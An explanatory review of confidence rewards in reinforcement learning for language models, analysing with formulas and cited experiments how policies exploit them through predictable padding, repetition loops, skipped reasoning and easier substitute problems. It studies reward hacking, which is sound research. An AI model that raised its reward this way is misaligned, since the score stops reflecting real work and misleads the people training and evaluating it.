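# How language models exploit confidence rewards: predictable filler, truncated reasoning and easier problems

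## Confidence as a training reward, and what counts as exploiting it

A confidence reward is a training signal computed from a language model's own probabilities, without checking its answers against an answer key. Researchers proposed it as a readily available substitute for answer keys in reinforcement learning, which is behind much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning. It works nearly as well as an answer key in some experiments, but in others the reward rises for reasons unrelated to solving the problem: the model pads its output with predictable text, leaves out difficult reasoning, or switches to an easier problem.

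### Next-token distributions and rollouts

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes a number for every token, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. Nearly all the probability may be on "4" after "2 + 2 =", while it may be spread over dozens of words after "The proof begins by". The model draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that ends the response.

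In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it is a rule for choosing the next token. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

### Training with an answer key, and without one

The standard method rewards rollouts that end in the right answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a model this way on mathematics, programming and logic. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a simple rule could check it against the answer key. In programming, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. Apart from a few formatting rules, the reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

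DeepSeek-AI chose not to use neural networks to grade reasoning tasks because, in its experience, neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in long training runs. The policy drifts towards outputs that score well but are not good. A confidence reward also comes from a neural network, so the same worry applies.

Confidence rewards are attractive because they are cheaper than checking answers against a key and can be used on more tasks. Writing an answer key for mathematics takes experts, and checking code takes thorough test suites and a safe place to run it. Many tasks have no key, and keys become harder to write as models pass human ability in some fields.

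Confidence can replace an answer key only if it correlates with correctness, and to some extent it does. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, sampled 64 responses per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On fairly hard competition problems, correct responses had higher confidence on average than incorrect ones. But the signal was weak, and picking the most confident response was less accurate than taking a majority vote among the same responses.

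Training a model on its own judgement adds no outside information, but *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that it can still help because the model may hold knowledge it rarely expresses. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, while finding the most probable response can be intractable. If probable responses tend to be correct, training can make the model produce them directly, without the search. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, and the evidence for it comes from responses that models wrote before they were rewarded for confidence. Training changes which responses models write, so the evidence may not apply afterwards.

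### One GRPO update

Most of the experiments on confidence rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO compares each rollout with others for the same problem.

1. The policy writes a group of G rollouts for each problem in a batch.
2. The reward function gives each rollout a number, r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group). A rollout that beats its group's average has a positive advantage.
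4. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. The algorithm tracks the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its old one, and uses the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ)A, where clip holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a token has moved that far in the favoured direction, the incentive to move it further in the same update disappears.
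5. A penalty, β times an estimate of the KL divergence, discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually its own starting point. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each token the estimate is q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

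The update leaves a slightly different policy, which writes the next batch of rollouts.

Step 3 matters a great deal for what follows. Suppose four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0 from an answer key. Their advantages are about 1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. Now suppose a confidence reward gives four rollouts 24.1, 24.0, 24.0 and 24.0. The advantages are exactly the same. Dividing by the standard deviation blows up a trivial difference in confidence until it pushes as hard as the difference between right and wrong. (A later variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, according to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025).)

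Rewards from an answer key also provide no training signal on some problems. If the rollouts for a problem are all right or all wrong, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero. Confidence scores almost never tie, so almost every problem changes the policy, including problems far beyond its ability.

### Four ways to score confidence

The literature uses several formulas, and the table shows the four that matter here. T is the number of tokens in the rollout, V the vocabulary size, pₜ the next-token distribution at position t, yₜ the token the policy wrote there, and U the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

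| Score | Formula | Intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ), where KL(U ‖ p) = −log V − (1/V) Σᵥ log p(v) | The score grows as the distribution moves away from treating all tokens alike. |
| Token-entropy reward | −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v) | The score is highest when one token holds nearly all the probability at each position. |
| Mean log-probability reward | (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | The score is high when the tokens in the response were, on average, likely ones. |
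| Raw probability reward | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ), or its logarithm | The score is the chance of producing exactly this response, so an extra token can never raise it. |

Self-certainty comes from Kang and colleagues. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares all four and, like several other papers, calls the mean log-probability reward "trajectory-level entropy", although its formula uses only the tokens in the response. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) prints the expansion of KL(U ‖ p) with its signs reversed, which would make it negative whenever p is not uniform, and a KL divergence cannot be negative.

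A four-token vocabulary shows how the scores differ. With probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, self-certainty is 0.43 and the token-entropy reward is −0.94. With 0.97 on the first token and 0.01 on each of the others, they are 2.08 and −0.17. With 0.9997 on the first and 0.0001 on each of the others, self-certainty is 5.52 and the entropy reward is −0.003. The entropy reward and the log-probability of the first token are then both close to their maximum of zero, but self-certainty has no maximum. It keeps growing as the unlikely tokens become even less likely, because its formula weights every token equally, including the many thousands in a real model's vocabulary that the policy will never write.

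Self-certainty and the token-entropy reward are calculated only from the policy's next-token distributions, not from the tokens it samples. Each sampled token still affects these scores indirectly, because it becomes part of the context for every later distribution. The other two scores depend directly on the sampled tokens.

### The case for confidence: Intuitor

The best-known demonstration is Intuitor, a method from *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Intuitor changes GRPO only by replacing the answer-key reward in step 2 with self-certainty. The self-certainty score affects training only through the advantage, which weights the rollout's tokens.

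The scorer is the model whose probabilities supply the score. Intuitor's main runs use an online scorer, meaning that the scorer is the current policy. A frozen scorer keeps its starting weights while the policy changes. In a side experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the policy soon exploited a frozen scorer.

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each update used 128 problems, with 7 rollouts per problem and a KL weight β of 0.005. The control was ordinary GRPO using the correct answers. The figures below are fractions of test problems solved.

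| Test | Before training | GRPO with answers | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 0.544 | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.673 | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.153 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.236 | 0.341 | 0.416 |

On MATH500, Intuitor achieved about three quarters of the gain from training with an answer key. More surprisingly, although neither model was trained on code, Intuitor's LiveCodeBench score rose by about two thirds while the answer-key model's fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues point to a change in style, with the Intuitor model tending to reason in prose before writing its program.

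Some of this improvement surely comes from learning to answer in a usable form rather than from better reasoning. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 9% of MATH500 before training, largely because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and 53% afterwards. A model does not learn that much mathematics from its own confidence in 58 updates, so the gain must come mostly from the form of its answers. The programming gain depended on the KL penalty. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.081 on LiveCodeBench, below where it started, though its MATH500 score still rose to 0.598.

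However, the mathematics result holds up on other models. Intuitor matched the answer-key run on Qwen2.5-7B (0.750 on MATH500 for both) and scored slightly higher on Qwen2.5-14B (0.770 against 0.758). For these runs, Zhao and colleagues had simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more rollouts to keep training stable. The two methods also scored almost the same on OLMo-2, a model from a different family. A confidence reward can clearly produce real improvement.

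### Exploits, real gains and sharpening

An exploit is a change in the policy's output that raises the confidence reward without improving the reasoning on the problem in the prompt. This excludes other training failures, in which accuracy and reward fall together, and real gains, in which the reward rises as intended because the policy works through the problem more carefully.

Response length alone doesn't show whether a model is exploiting a confidence reward or improving. In Intuitor's runs, both models improved, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became shorter as the nonsense disappeared, while the 3-billion-parameter model's became longer as it wrote out more steps. Editing the rollout is more informative. If deleting a passage lowers the confidence score but leaves the solution intact, the passage served only to raise the score. If restoring missing reasoning lowers the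 score, the reward favoured leaving it out.

Exploitation often ends in collapse, a large and lasting fall in accuracy while the confidence reward stays high or rises. But the two are distinct, because a model can start exploiting the reward while its accuracy is steady, and training can damage a model without any exploitation.

It is harder to distinguish an exploit from sharpening, in which training concentrates the policy's probability on responses that already scored well, so the model becomes surer of an answer it already favoured. When the reward is the logarithm of a response's probability under the starting model, and a KL penalty of weight β ties the policy to that model, Huang and colleagues show that the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π · exp((log π)/β), where π is its starting probability. This equals π raised to the power 1 + 1/β. If a model splits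 its probability 60 to 40 between two responses and β is 0.1, the power is 11 and the split becomes roughly 99 to 1, regardless of which response is correct.

A sharpened policy still attempts the problem it was given, using reasoning it could already produce, but does so more consistently. An exploiting policy instead adds or removes material because of the effect on the score. The two can look alike when the model's most likely answer is wrong, because sharpening then raises the reward without any benefit. Better problems or a better starting model can make sharpening useful, but they don't remove the incentive to exploit, since an exploit still raises the reward when the most likely answer is right.

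To study sharpening one problem at a time, He and colleagues drew 25 problems at random from MATH500 and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each, for 100 passes with 8 rollouts per pass. They used mean log-probability as the reward and trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO. Throughout training, they checked the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable token.

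Training changed that answer from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only grew more confident in its original answer. The direction seemed to depend on whether the highest-scoring rollout in each group was usually correct. On the problem where the answer became wrong, the top rollout alternated between right and wrong answers.

In experiments by He et al., self-training made a model more accurate than its own initial majority vote, which sharpening alone could not do. They used a related reward that scores each rollout on whether it agrees with the group's most common answer. Before training, a majority vote over 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.8% of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. After training on those problems without answers, single samples averaged 68.1%. He et al. also prove that if the most common answer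 stays the most common and every update makes some progress, its probability converges to one, whether it is right or wrong. Under those conditions, training could not improve on the initial majority vote.

The likely explanation is that training on one problem changes the model's answers to others. He and colleagues tested this by training on six problems, one at a time, whose highest-scoring rollouts were mostly wrong. The answers to two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. This is weak evidence, because the answers to the same two problems had also become correct in the 25-problem experiment, so they may have needed only a small change. But it does mean that a reward can reinforce a wrong answer to one problem and still make the model better at another.

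## Why the score can rise when the reasoning does not improve

Self-certainty, the token-entropy reward and the mean log-probability reward are all averages over the tokens of a response. Adding tokens that score above the average or removing tokens that score below it raises the reward, even if no single token's score improves. The raw probability reward is the product of the token probabilities, so adding tokens never raises it and removing them almost always does.

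### Adding and deleting tokens

Suppose a response has T tokens with an average score of m. Adding k tokens that average a gives a new average of

m + k(a − m)/(T + k),

which is higher than m exactly when a is higher than m. Deleting k tokens that average d gives

m + k(m − d)/(T − k),

which is higher than m exactly when d is lower than m.

A 200-token response might realistically have an average self-certainty of 20, since Jin and colleagues recorded 23.8 early in training for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But the scale varies a lot between models. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, recorded about 55 for Qwen3-1.7B, so it is only meaningful to compare scores from the same model.

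| Response | Tokens | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 4,000 | 20.0 |
| With 100 extra tokens averaging 30 | 300 | 7,000 | 23.3 |
| Without 50 tokens averaging 12 | 150 | 3,400 | 22.7 |
| With both changes | 250 | 6,400 | 25.6 |
| Replaced by 100 tokens averaging 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 30.0 |

The extra 100 tokens could be a useful check of the answer, the same sentence over and over, or the solution to a much easier problem. The formula applies the same calculation to all of them, so padding counts as adding tokens and truncation as deleting them. Substitution counts as adding tokens if the easier problem follows the original one, and as both deleting and adding them if it replaces the original. The problem in the prompt affects the score only as context for the next-token distributions, so the score does not directly measure whether the response addresses that problem.

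Padding has diminishing returns. With 800 extra tokens averaging 30, the score is 28, and more of the same padding can't raise it above 30. Replacing the whole response with text that averages 30 gives a score of 30.

These figures assume that the other tokens keep their scores. That holds when the deleted text comes at the end of a response, because later tokens can't affect earlier distributions. But deleting a step from the middle changes the context for everything after it, and an answer is usually harder to predict without the working that leads to it. In the example, the remaining 150 tokens would have to lose 400 points in total, or about 2.7 each, to cancel the gain from deleting the other 50.

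The same effect lets a confidence reward encourage good reasoning. Suppose the policy adds 50 tokens of careful working that score only 18 on average. On their own, they lower the response's average to 19.6. But if they make the rest of the solution predictable enough to raise its total score by more than 100 points, the average rises above 20. Zhao and colleagues expect self-certainty to work roughly like this, with more detailed steps making the model surer of its final answer. However, predictable text at the end of the response raises the score even if it makes nothing else clearer.

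### Why a summed score favours only deletion

Extra tokens can't raise the logarithm of a response's raw probability, because it is a sum of terms that are never above zero. If a response has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the raw probability of the whole response is only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

| Response | Summed log-probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens at 0.9 | −21.1 | −0.105 |
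| 100 tokens at 0.9 | −10.5 | −0.105 |
| 200 tokens at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99 | −22.1 | −0.074 |

Halving the response makes it about 38,000 times more probable, whichever half is removed. Summing the log-probabilities rewards deleting a repeated sentence as much as deleting the key step of a proof, unless one of them has a lower probability. Averaging them removes this general preference for short responses. It can still reward a cut, but only if the deleted tokens are less likely on average than the rest.

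He and colleagues suggest that dividing by length would probably reduce the bias towards brevity. But highly predictable extra text raises the average even though it lowers the sum, as the last row of the table shows. When Zhao and colleagues tried both versions, responses became shorter with the sum and longer with the average, although the two runs used models of different sizes.

*No Free Lunch* (2025), a study of several rewards that need no answer key, argues that these rewards are partly equivalent in theory. The three averaged scores do share the same add-and-delete rule, although the text that counts as predictable can differ between them. The raw probability reward follows a different rule.

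### How small a gain is enough

GRPO divides each response's lead over the group average by the group's standard deviation, so even a lead of a few points can be a meaningful incentive.

If six rollouts in a group of seven, the size in Intuitor's main runs, tie and the seventh scores δ higher, the group's mean is δ/7 above the six and 6δ/7 below the seventh. The standard deviation, taking the seven as the whole population, is √6 · δ/7. Dividing the seventh rollout's distance from the mean by the standard deviation cancels δ and gives an advantage of √6, or about 2.45. Each of the other six gets about −0.41. These advantages are the same whether δ is 3 or 0.003, as long as δ is much larger than the tiny constant that programs often add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

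Lu and colleagues prove that the advantage in a group of a given size is largest when one rollout scores higher than the rest and the rest are tied. They use the sample standard deviation, which makes the limit 2.27 for seven rollouts. A very small lead over a tied group therefore produces the same advantage as a large one, so a ceiling on the score gives little protection. Mean log-probability can't go above zero, but a rise from −0.105 to −0.074 is enough to produce the maximum advantage if the other rollouts stay at −0.105.

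Real rollouts rarely tie, so suppose instead that the other six score 19.5, 19.7, 19.9, 20.1, 20.3 and 20.5. A seventh that scores 20.0 has an advantage of zero. If it is the 200-token response from before, adding 100 tokens that average 30 raises its advantage to 2.36, and adding just 15 such tokens raises it to 1.5. The padding also shrinks the differences among the other responses' advantages. Adding the 100 tokens lowers the advantage of the response that scored 20.5 from 1.6 to 0.02. If that response were the only correct one in the group, the update would barely reinforce it.

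Kang and colleagues print two answers to a word problem about the price of glasses. The correct one has a self-certainty of 17.81 and the incorrect one 17.13, so the difference the reward is supposed to detect is 0.68. In the 200-token example, 15 tokens of padding raise the score by 0.70. The comparison is rough, since it uses one pair of answers and invented padding, but it suggests that a little added text might be enough to outweigh a mistake.

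### Every token gets the credit

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so when a padded rollout has an advantage of 2.45, GRPO rewards the padding as much as the solution.

The update may not make the solution itself more likely. If all seven rollouts contain the same solution and one continues with 100 tokens of filler, the padded rollout has an advantage of 2.45 and the other six have −0.41 each. Advantages in a group always sum to zero, so these roughly cancel on the shared text. Most of these experiments use a version of GRPO that also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which weakens the push from the longer rollout and makes the net effect on the shared solution somewhat negative. The filler appears in only one rollout, so nothing cancels its positive push. The update mostly changes what happens just after the solution, where six rollouts stopped and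 one continued.

When truncation raises the score, the update can make the skipped step less likely, even if that step was correct. If one rollout skips a difficult step and scores higher than the other six, the step's tokens appear only in those six, which all have negative advantages.

### Steering towards predictable contexts

The token a policy samples affects self-certainty and token entropy only by changing the context for later tokens. If the policy could continue with either "Let x be" or "So the answer is", these rewards favour the opening that leads to more predictable text. Mean log-probability does too, but it also rewards sampling a likely token.

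Lu and colleagues use a toy model to show where this can lead. The policy writes two tokens from a vocabulary of three, B, C and W, and the response is correct if the first token is C. At the second position, self-certainty is 0 after B, 2 after C and 4 after W, and training can't change these values. At the start of training, the policy chooses B as the first token with probability 0.80, C with 0.19 and W with 0.01.

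Every rollout has the same self-certainty at the first position, so that part of the score cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The remaining differences come from the second position, where W scores highest, then C, then B. Training therefore moves probability away from B. The chance of a correct response rises from 19% to 51.5%, then falls towards zero as probability shifts to W. Expected self-certainty keeps rising throughout the fall. If the policy always chose its most likely token, its accuracy would go from zero to 100% and back to zero.

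Responses in the toy model are always two tokens long, so the policy can gain confidence and lose accuracy without changing their length. Early gains in accuracy aren't much reassurance either, because the same push that first makes the policy more accurate later makes it inaccurate.

Lu and colleagues chose the numbers to produce this result. They also left out the KL penalty and assumed infinitely small updates, so the toy model shows only that such a collapse is possible. But one did occur in their experiments when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with self-certainty as the reward. Between steps 30 and 80, its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73% to zero. Self-certainty also became more uneven within responses, in this model and two others. That would be expected if some very predictable stretches were raising the average, but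 it doesn't prove that they were.

### Does self-certainty ignore length?

Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work reported that it was less biased towards long responses than entropy or perplexity (which carries the same information as mean log-probability). If so, padding should be less of a concern with self-certainty.

Kang and colleagues plotted several confidence measures against response length, using 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LiveBench-Math, a collection of mathematics problems. One measure, self-certainty, was "largely invariant" to length, while longer responses tended to score higher on the others. On another set of problems, responses that never reached an answer, often because they repeated themselves or rambled, received low self-certainty scores but favourable perplexity scores. Kang and colleagues concluded that models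 couldn't inflate self-certainty by writing longer but meaningless reasoning.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment. Kang and colleagues chose among finished responses rather than training a model to raise its score. In terms of the add-and-delete rule, their plot suggests that the extra text in a typical long response scores about the same as the rest. It gives little evidence about unusual text that scores much higher. Such text can affect a best-of-64 choice only if one of the 64 responses happens to contain it, whereas training makes it more common each time it appears, just as W grew from 1% in the toy model. The plot also covers responses to many different questions, while GRPO compares responses to the same question.

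Kang and colleagues warn that a few responses with spuriously high scores can distort the selection. Such a response causes one wrong choice during selection, but during training the update reinforces it most.

Later experiments contradict the stronger claim. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with the same settings as Zhao and colleagues, but for about six passes through the MATH problems instead of one. Responses eventually grew longer as accuracy fell, and the model added unrelated questions after its answers. In Jin and colleagues' programming experiments, training on self-certainty made responses much shorter. The starting models may explain some of the difference, since Jin and colleagues' model initially wrote responses of about 7,300 tokens, which left more room for shortening.

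Self-certainty may well have no built-in preference for long or short responses, but a policy can still change the length of its responses to raise the score. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that self-certainty is harder to exploit than the alternatives. In the runs by Ghimire and colleagues, accuracy fell first with the token-entropy reward, then with mean log-probability, and last with self-certainty.

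## Padding with predictable text

Padding means adding text that the scorer can easily predict, which raises a response's average score without improving the solution. The extra text might restate the answer, explain something already clear, or solve another problem. The extreme form is a repetition loop, in which the policy repeats the same line, word or character, often until it reaches the length limit.

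### Why repetition feeds itself

Language models got stuck in loops long before anyone rewarded them for confidence. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using beam search. This method keeps several candidate continuations at once and looks for the most probable text overall. Given a news item about unicorns in the Andes, the search repeated the name of a Mexican university again and again. When the search kept many more candidates, it stopped straight after the prompt, as expected when the score is a sum of log-probabilities, because each extra token can only lower it. Human writers, by contrast, mixed very predictable words with surprising ones.

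A feedback effect caused the loops. Each time a phrase appeared in the context, GPT-2 gave it a higher probability of appearing again. Holtzman and colleagues saw this with the vast majority of phrases they tested, whatever their length, and even with randomly sampled ones.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repetition changes token probabilities in a 750-million-parameter model that they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability rose with further copies and then levelled off. It rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with.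 This is a problem for a confidence reward, because a policy mostly writes sentences to which it already assigns high probability.

Larger models show the same effect. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability LLaMA-7B gave to "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten copies were enough to raise sentence probabilities sharply in every model tested, from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Even the probability of random token strings rose from near zero to near one. Xu and colleagues had found a weaker effect for random strings, and Yan and colleagues suggest the effect was stronger in their own models because these were larger and trained on more data.

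The copies don't have to be exact. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues kept only two tokens of a sentence and replaced the rest with new random tokens each time. The first token still raised the probability of the second, from about 0 to 0.4 if they were adjacent and to 0.2 if they were further apart. A list whose items follow one template should therefore get some of the benefit of a loop, even though the wording changes. The effect also grew with model size, so there is little reason to expect padding to work less well on a larger scorer.

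Models probably learn to repeat themselves from their training text. Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage of English Wikipedia, the more likely it was to appear again. A model has to learn this pattern to predict text well. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and in a model's output. Loops also became much rarer when they dropped some of the model's attention to repeated words during training, which is better evidence than the correlation alone.

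People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues measured a rate of 0.02% in their Wikipedia data. Models seem to learn from repeated words and phrases that repetition is likely, and then apply this to whole sentences. Their training text contains few examples of sentence repetition ending. Xu and colleagues reversed the effect by fine-tuning their model on artificial loops, with a target that made each copy half as probable as the one before.

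### How loops get into training

A policy must produce a loop before the reward can reinforce it, and ordinary sampling makes loops rare. When the model trained by Xu and colleagues always chose its most probable word, 44% of the four-word sequences in its output were duplicates. With nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely words, the figure was 1.4%, close to the 1.1% in human text. Reinforcement learning also uses random sampling, so a good starting model should rarely loop on easy problems. But one high-scoring loop in a group is enough for GRPO to start reinforcing it.

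Models also get stuck repeating themselves on difficult problems. For *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues collected 700 tasks that tend to trap reasoning models in loops, such as long division to many digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, and Claude Opus 4.1 in thinking mode looped on 4.7%. On the 2025 AIME, a hard but more ordinary test, no model looped on more than 10% of the problems. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, reduced the looping but didn't eliminate it.

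Duan and colleagues also found that as a 14-billion-parameter model began to loop, the entropy of its next-token distribution fell abruptly towards zero. Loops of whole statements usually began when the model was stuck and had written a run of sentences opening with words like "But" and "Wait", which many continuations could plausibly follow. Those uncertain sentences lower an averaged confidence score, and the loop then raises it. On a problem that the policy can't solve, a confidence reward may therefore favour the rollout that starts looping soonest.

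### Why a loop runs to the limit

In the earlier examples of padding, every added token had the same average score. In a loop, the score improves as the copies accumulate, which changes the incentive. Suppose the policy has written 300 tokens of a solution with a mean log-probability of −0.3, then starts repeating a 20-token sentence. Each token has a probability of 0.5 in the first copy, 0.8 in the second, 0.95 in the third and 0.99 from then on. These numbers are invented, but they rise and level off like the probabilities Xu and colleagues measured.

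| Copies of the sentence | Tokens in the response | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | −0.300 |
| 1 | 320 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 360 | −0.304 |
| 4 | 380 | −0.288 |
| 10 | 500 | −0.222 |
| As many as fit | 3,072 | −0.044 |

With one to three copies of the sentence, the response scores lower than it does with none. The fourth copy raises the score above that baseline, and every later copy raises it further. The reward therefore encourages repetition only when it is long, and a rollout that never stops scores highest.

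When rollouts are graded against an answer key, one that reaches the length limit before giving an answer gets no reward, however predictable its text is. A confidence reward lacks this check because it scores unfinished responses the same way as finished ones.

### Training runs that ended in repetition

Zhao and colleagues expected the token-entropy reward to cause loops. To test this, they chose Qwen2.5-1.5B because it already repeated itself quite often, and trained it with this reward on the MATH problems. After a few updates, the model wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. The formula they print has the opposite sign and would reward high entropy, but their description and the result both fit a reward for low entropy.

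They also trained Qwen2.5-3B with random rewards of 0 or 1, and its performance became much worse. In this set-up, a fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of exploitation. The repeated character is stronger evidence, because a token-entropy reward favours that kind of output.

A better starting model delayed the problem. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B twice, once with the token-entropy reward and once with self-certainty, making two passes through the data each time. Both runs reached a similar peak accuracy. The self-certainty run then stayed near its peak, while the token-entropy run declined steadily and tended to produce longer responses.

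When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with mean log-probability as the reward, it produced longer responses and training soon became unstable. The model was already prone to repetition, so we can't tell from this run whether a better model would have done the same.

Ghimire and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for 300 updates with each of the three averaged rewards. In every case, accuracy rose quickly during the first pass through the data and later fell, though it fell latest with self-certainty. Responses began to grow longer around when accuracy began to drop.

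The sample outputs show that some of the extra length was repetition. One problem defines z as cos(4π/7) + i sin(4π/7) and asks for the value of a sum of three fractions in z. The model trained on mean log-probability rewrites z as an exponential, squares it, and subtracts a full turn from the angle, which gives an exponent of i(8π/7 − 14π/7). Instead of simplifying the bracket to −6π/7, it then repeats the same line dozens of times until the output breaks off. Every copy is mathematically correct, so a check for false statements would find nothing wrong.

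The token-entropy model gets stuck even sooner. In another problem, the task is to find the remainder when 2001 · 2002 · 2003 · 2004 · 2005 is divided by 19. The model writes that its first step is to evaluate 2001, then repeats "2001" on well over a hundred consecutive lines. The output stops in the middle of the number, so the last line is "20". The first step only required finding that 2001 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 19.

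Ghimire and colleagues print only one such output for each reward, but they describe repetition as the general failure of both entropy-type rewards. The self-certainty model added unrelated problems instead.

In both samples the loop starts before the model reaches an answer, so it uses up the space that the rest of the solution needed. Padding after the answer can be much harder to notice, because a grader that checks only the boxed result would still mark the response correct, and accuracy would look normal while the padding grew.

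He and colleagues found the same pattern with another model and harder problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a large set of mathematics questions, with five different rewards, and tuned the training settings separately for each. With token entropy or mean log-probability as the reward, the model ended up repeating itself. Its entropy fell because it repeated likely tokens, without a matching improvement in its answers. With self-certainty or majority voting, performance declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data, while raw probability made responses too short.

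The separate tuning makes it unlikely that one bad setting caused the loops. The three studies also agree that averaging entropy or log-probability over a response eventually rewards repetition. But every model in these runs was a Qwen model with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so it's less clear how soon larger models or models from other families would start to loop.

### Why self-certainty is slower to reward loops

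Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to entropy being a weaker signal of confidence. A more specific explanation may lie in the formulas. Before softmax turns them into probabilities, the numbers that a model computes for each token are called logits. Rewriting self-certainty in terms of logits gives

KL(U ‖ p) = log Σᵥ exp(zᵥ) − mean(z) − log V,

where zᵥ is the logit of token v and V is the vocabulary size. When one token holds nearly all the probability, the first term is almost equal to that token's logit. Self-certainty then depends on how far the top logit stands above the average one.

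A loop gets nearly the maximum token-entropy reward, so hardly any other text can score higher. But two distributions that both put 99.99% on one token can differ a lot in self-certainty, depending on the gap between the top logit and the average logit. A loop may therefore have lower self-certainty than some other predictable text, such as a routine calculation in a familiar format. This would fit the low self-certainty that Kang and colleagues measured in repetitive responses that never reached an answer. It would also fit the appended problems in the run by Ghimire and colleagues. But nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, for example by comparing the self-certainty of loops and appended problems written by the same policy.

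Rewarding self-certainty does not prevent repetition either. Duan and colleagues found that the largest logit rose sharply as a loop began, which should also raise self-certainty unless the average logit rises with it. Zhao and colleagues report that noisy training data, such as incomplete questions, can push a model trained on self-certainty towards repetitive output. They found that test scores usually fell only slightly and that the model recovered quickly once training resumed on cleaner data.

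### When a longer response isn't padding

Intuitor also makes responses longer while accuracy improves. Qwen2.5-3B wrote considerably longer solutions under Intuitor than when trained with an answer key. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, responses grew steadily longer while the MATH score rose from 0.436 to 0.476. The longer runs by Ghimire and colleagues suggest that the same recipe can add useful steps at first and padding later, and both would make responses longer.

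Researchers can distinguish useful steps from padding by deleting the added text. If that text comes before the answer, they need to have the model continue from the cut many times and check whether its answers get worse.

Text after the final answer is easier to judge. A model writes from left to right, so this text can't improve the answer unless the model goes back and corrects it. Comparing the average score with and without this text is enough to show whether it raised the reward.

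The programming runs by Zhao and colleagues contain a borderline case of padding. As training on self-certainty progressed, the model began to plan its programs in prose before writing them and to explain them afterwards. The plan can plausibly improve the program, but the explanation can't, because the program is already finished. In one example from the 50th update, the model lists the three functions in the code, describes what each one does, and ends by saying that the program should work. Much of this restates the code, so it is probably easy to predict.

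Zhao and colleagues interpret such explanations as a way for the model to understand its own output better. But if the explanations raise the average score, they count as padding, even if a human reader finds them helpful. Comparing the average score with and without the ending would show whether they raise it.

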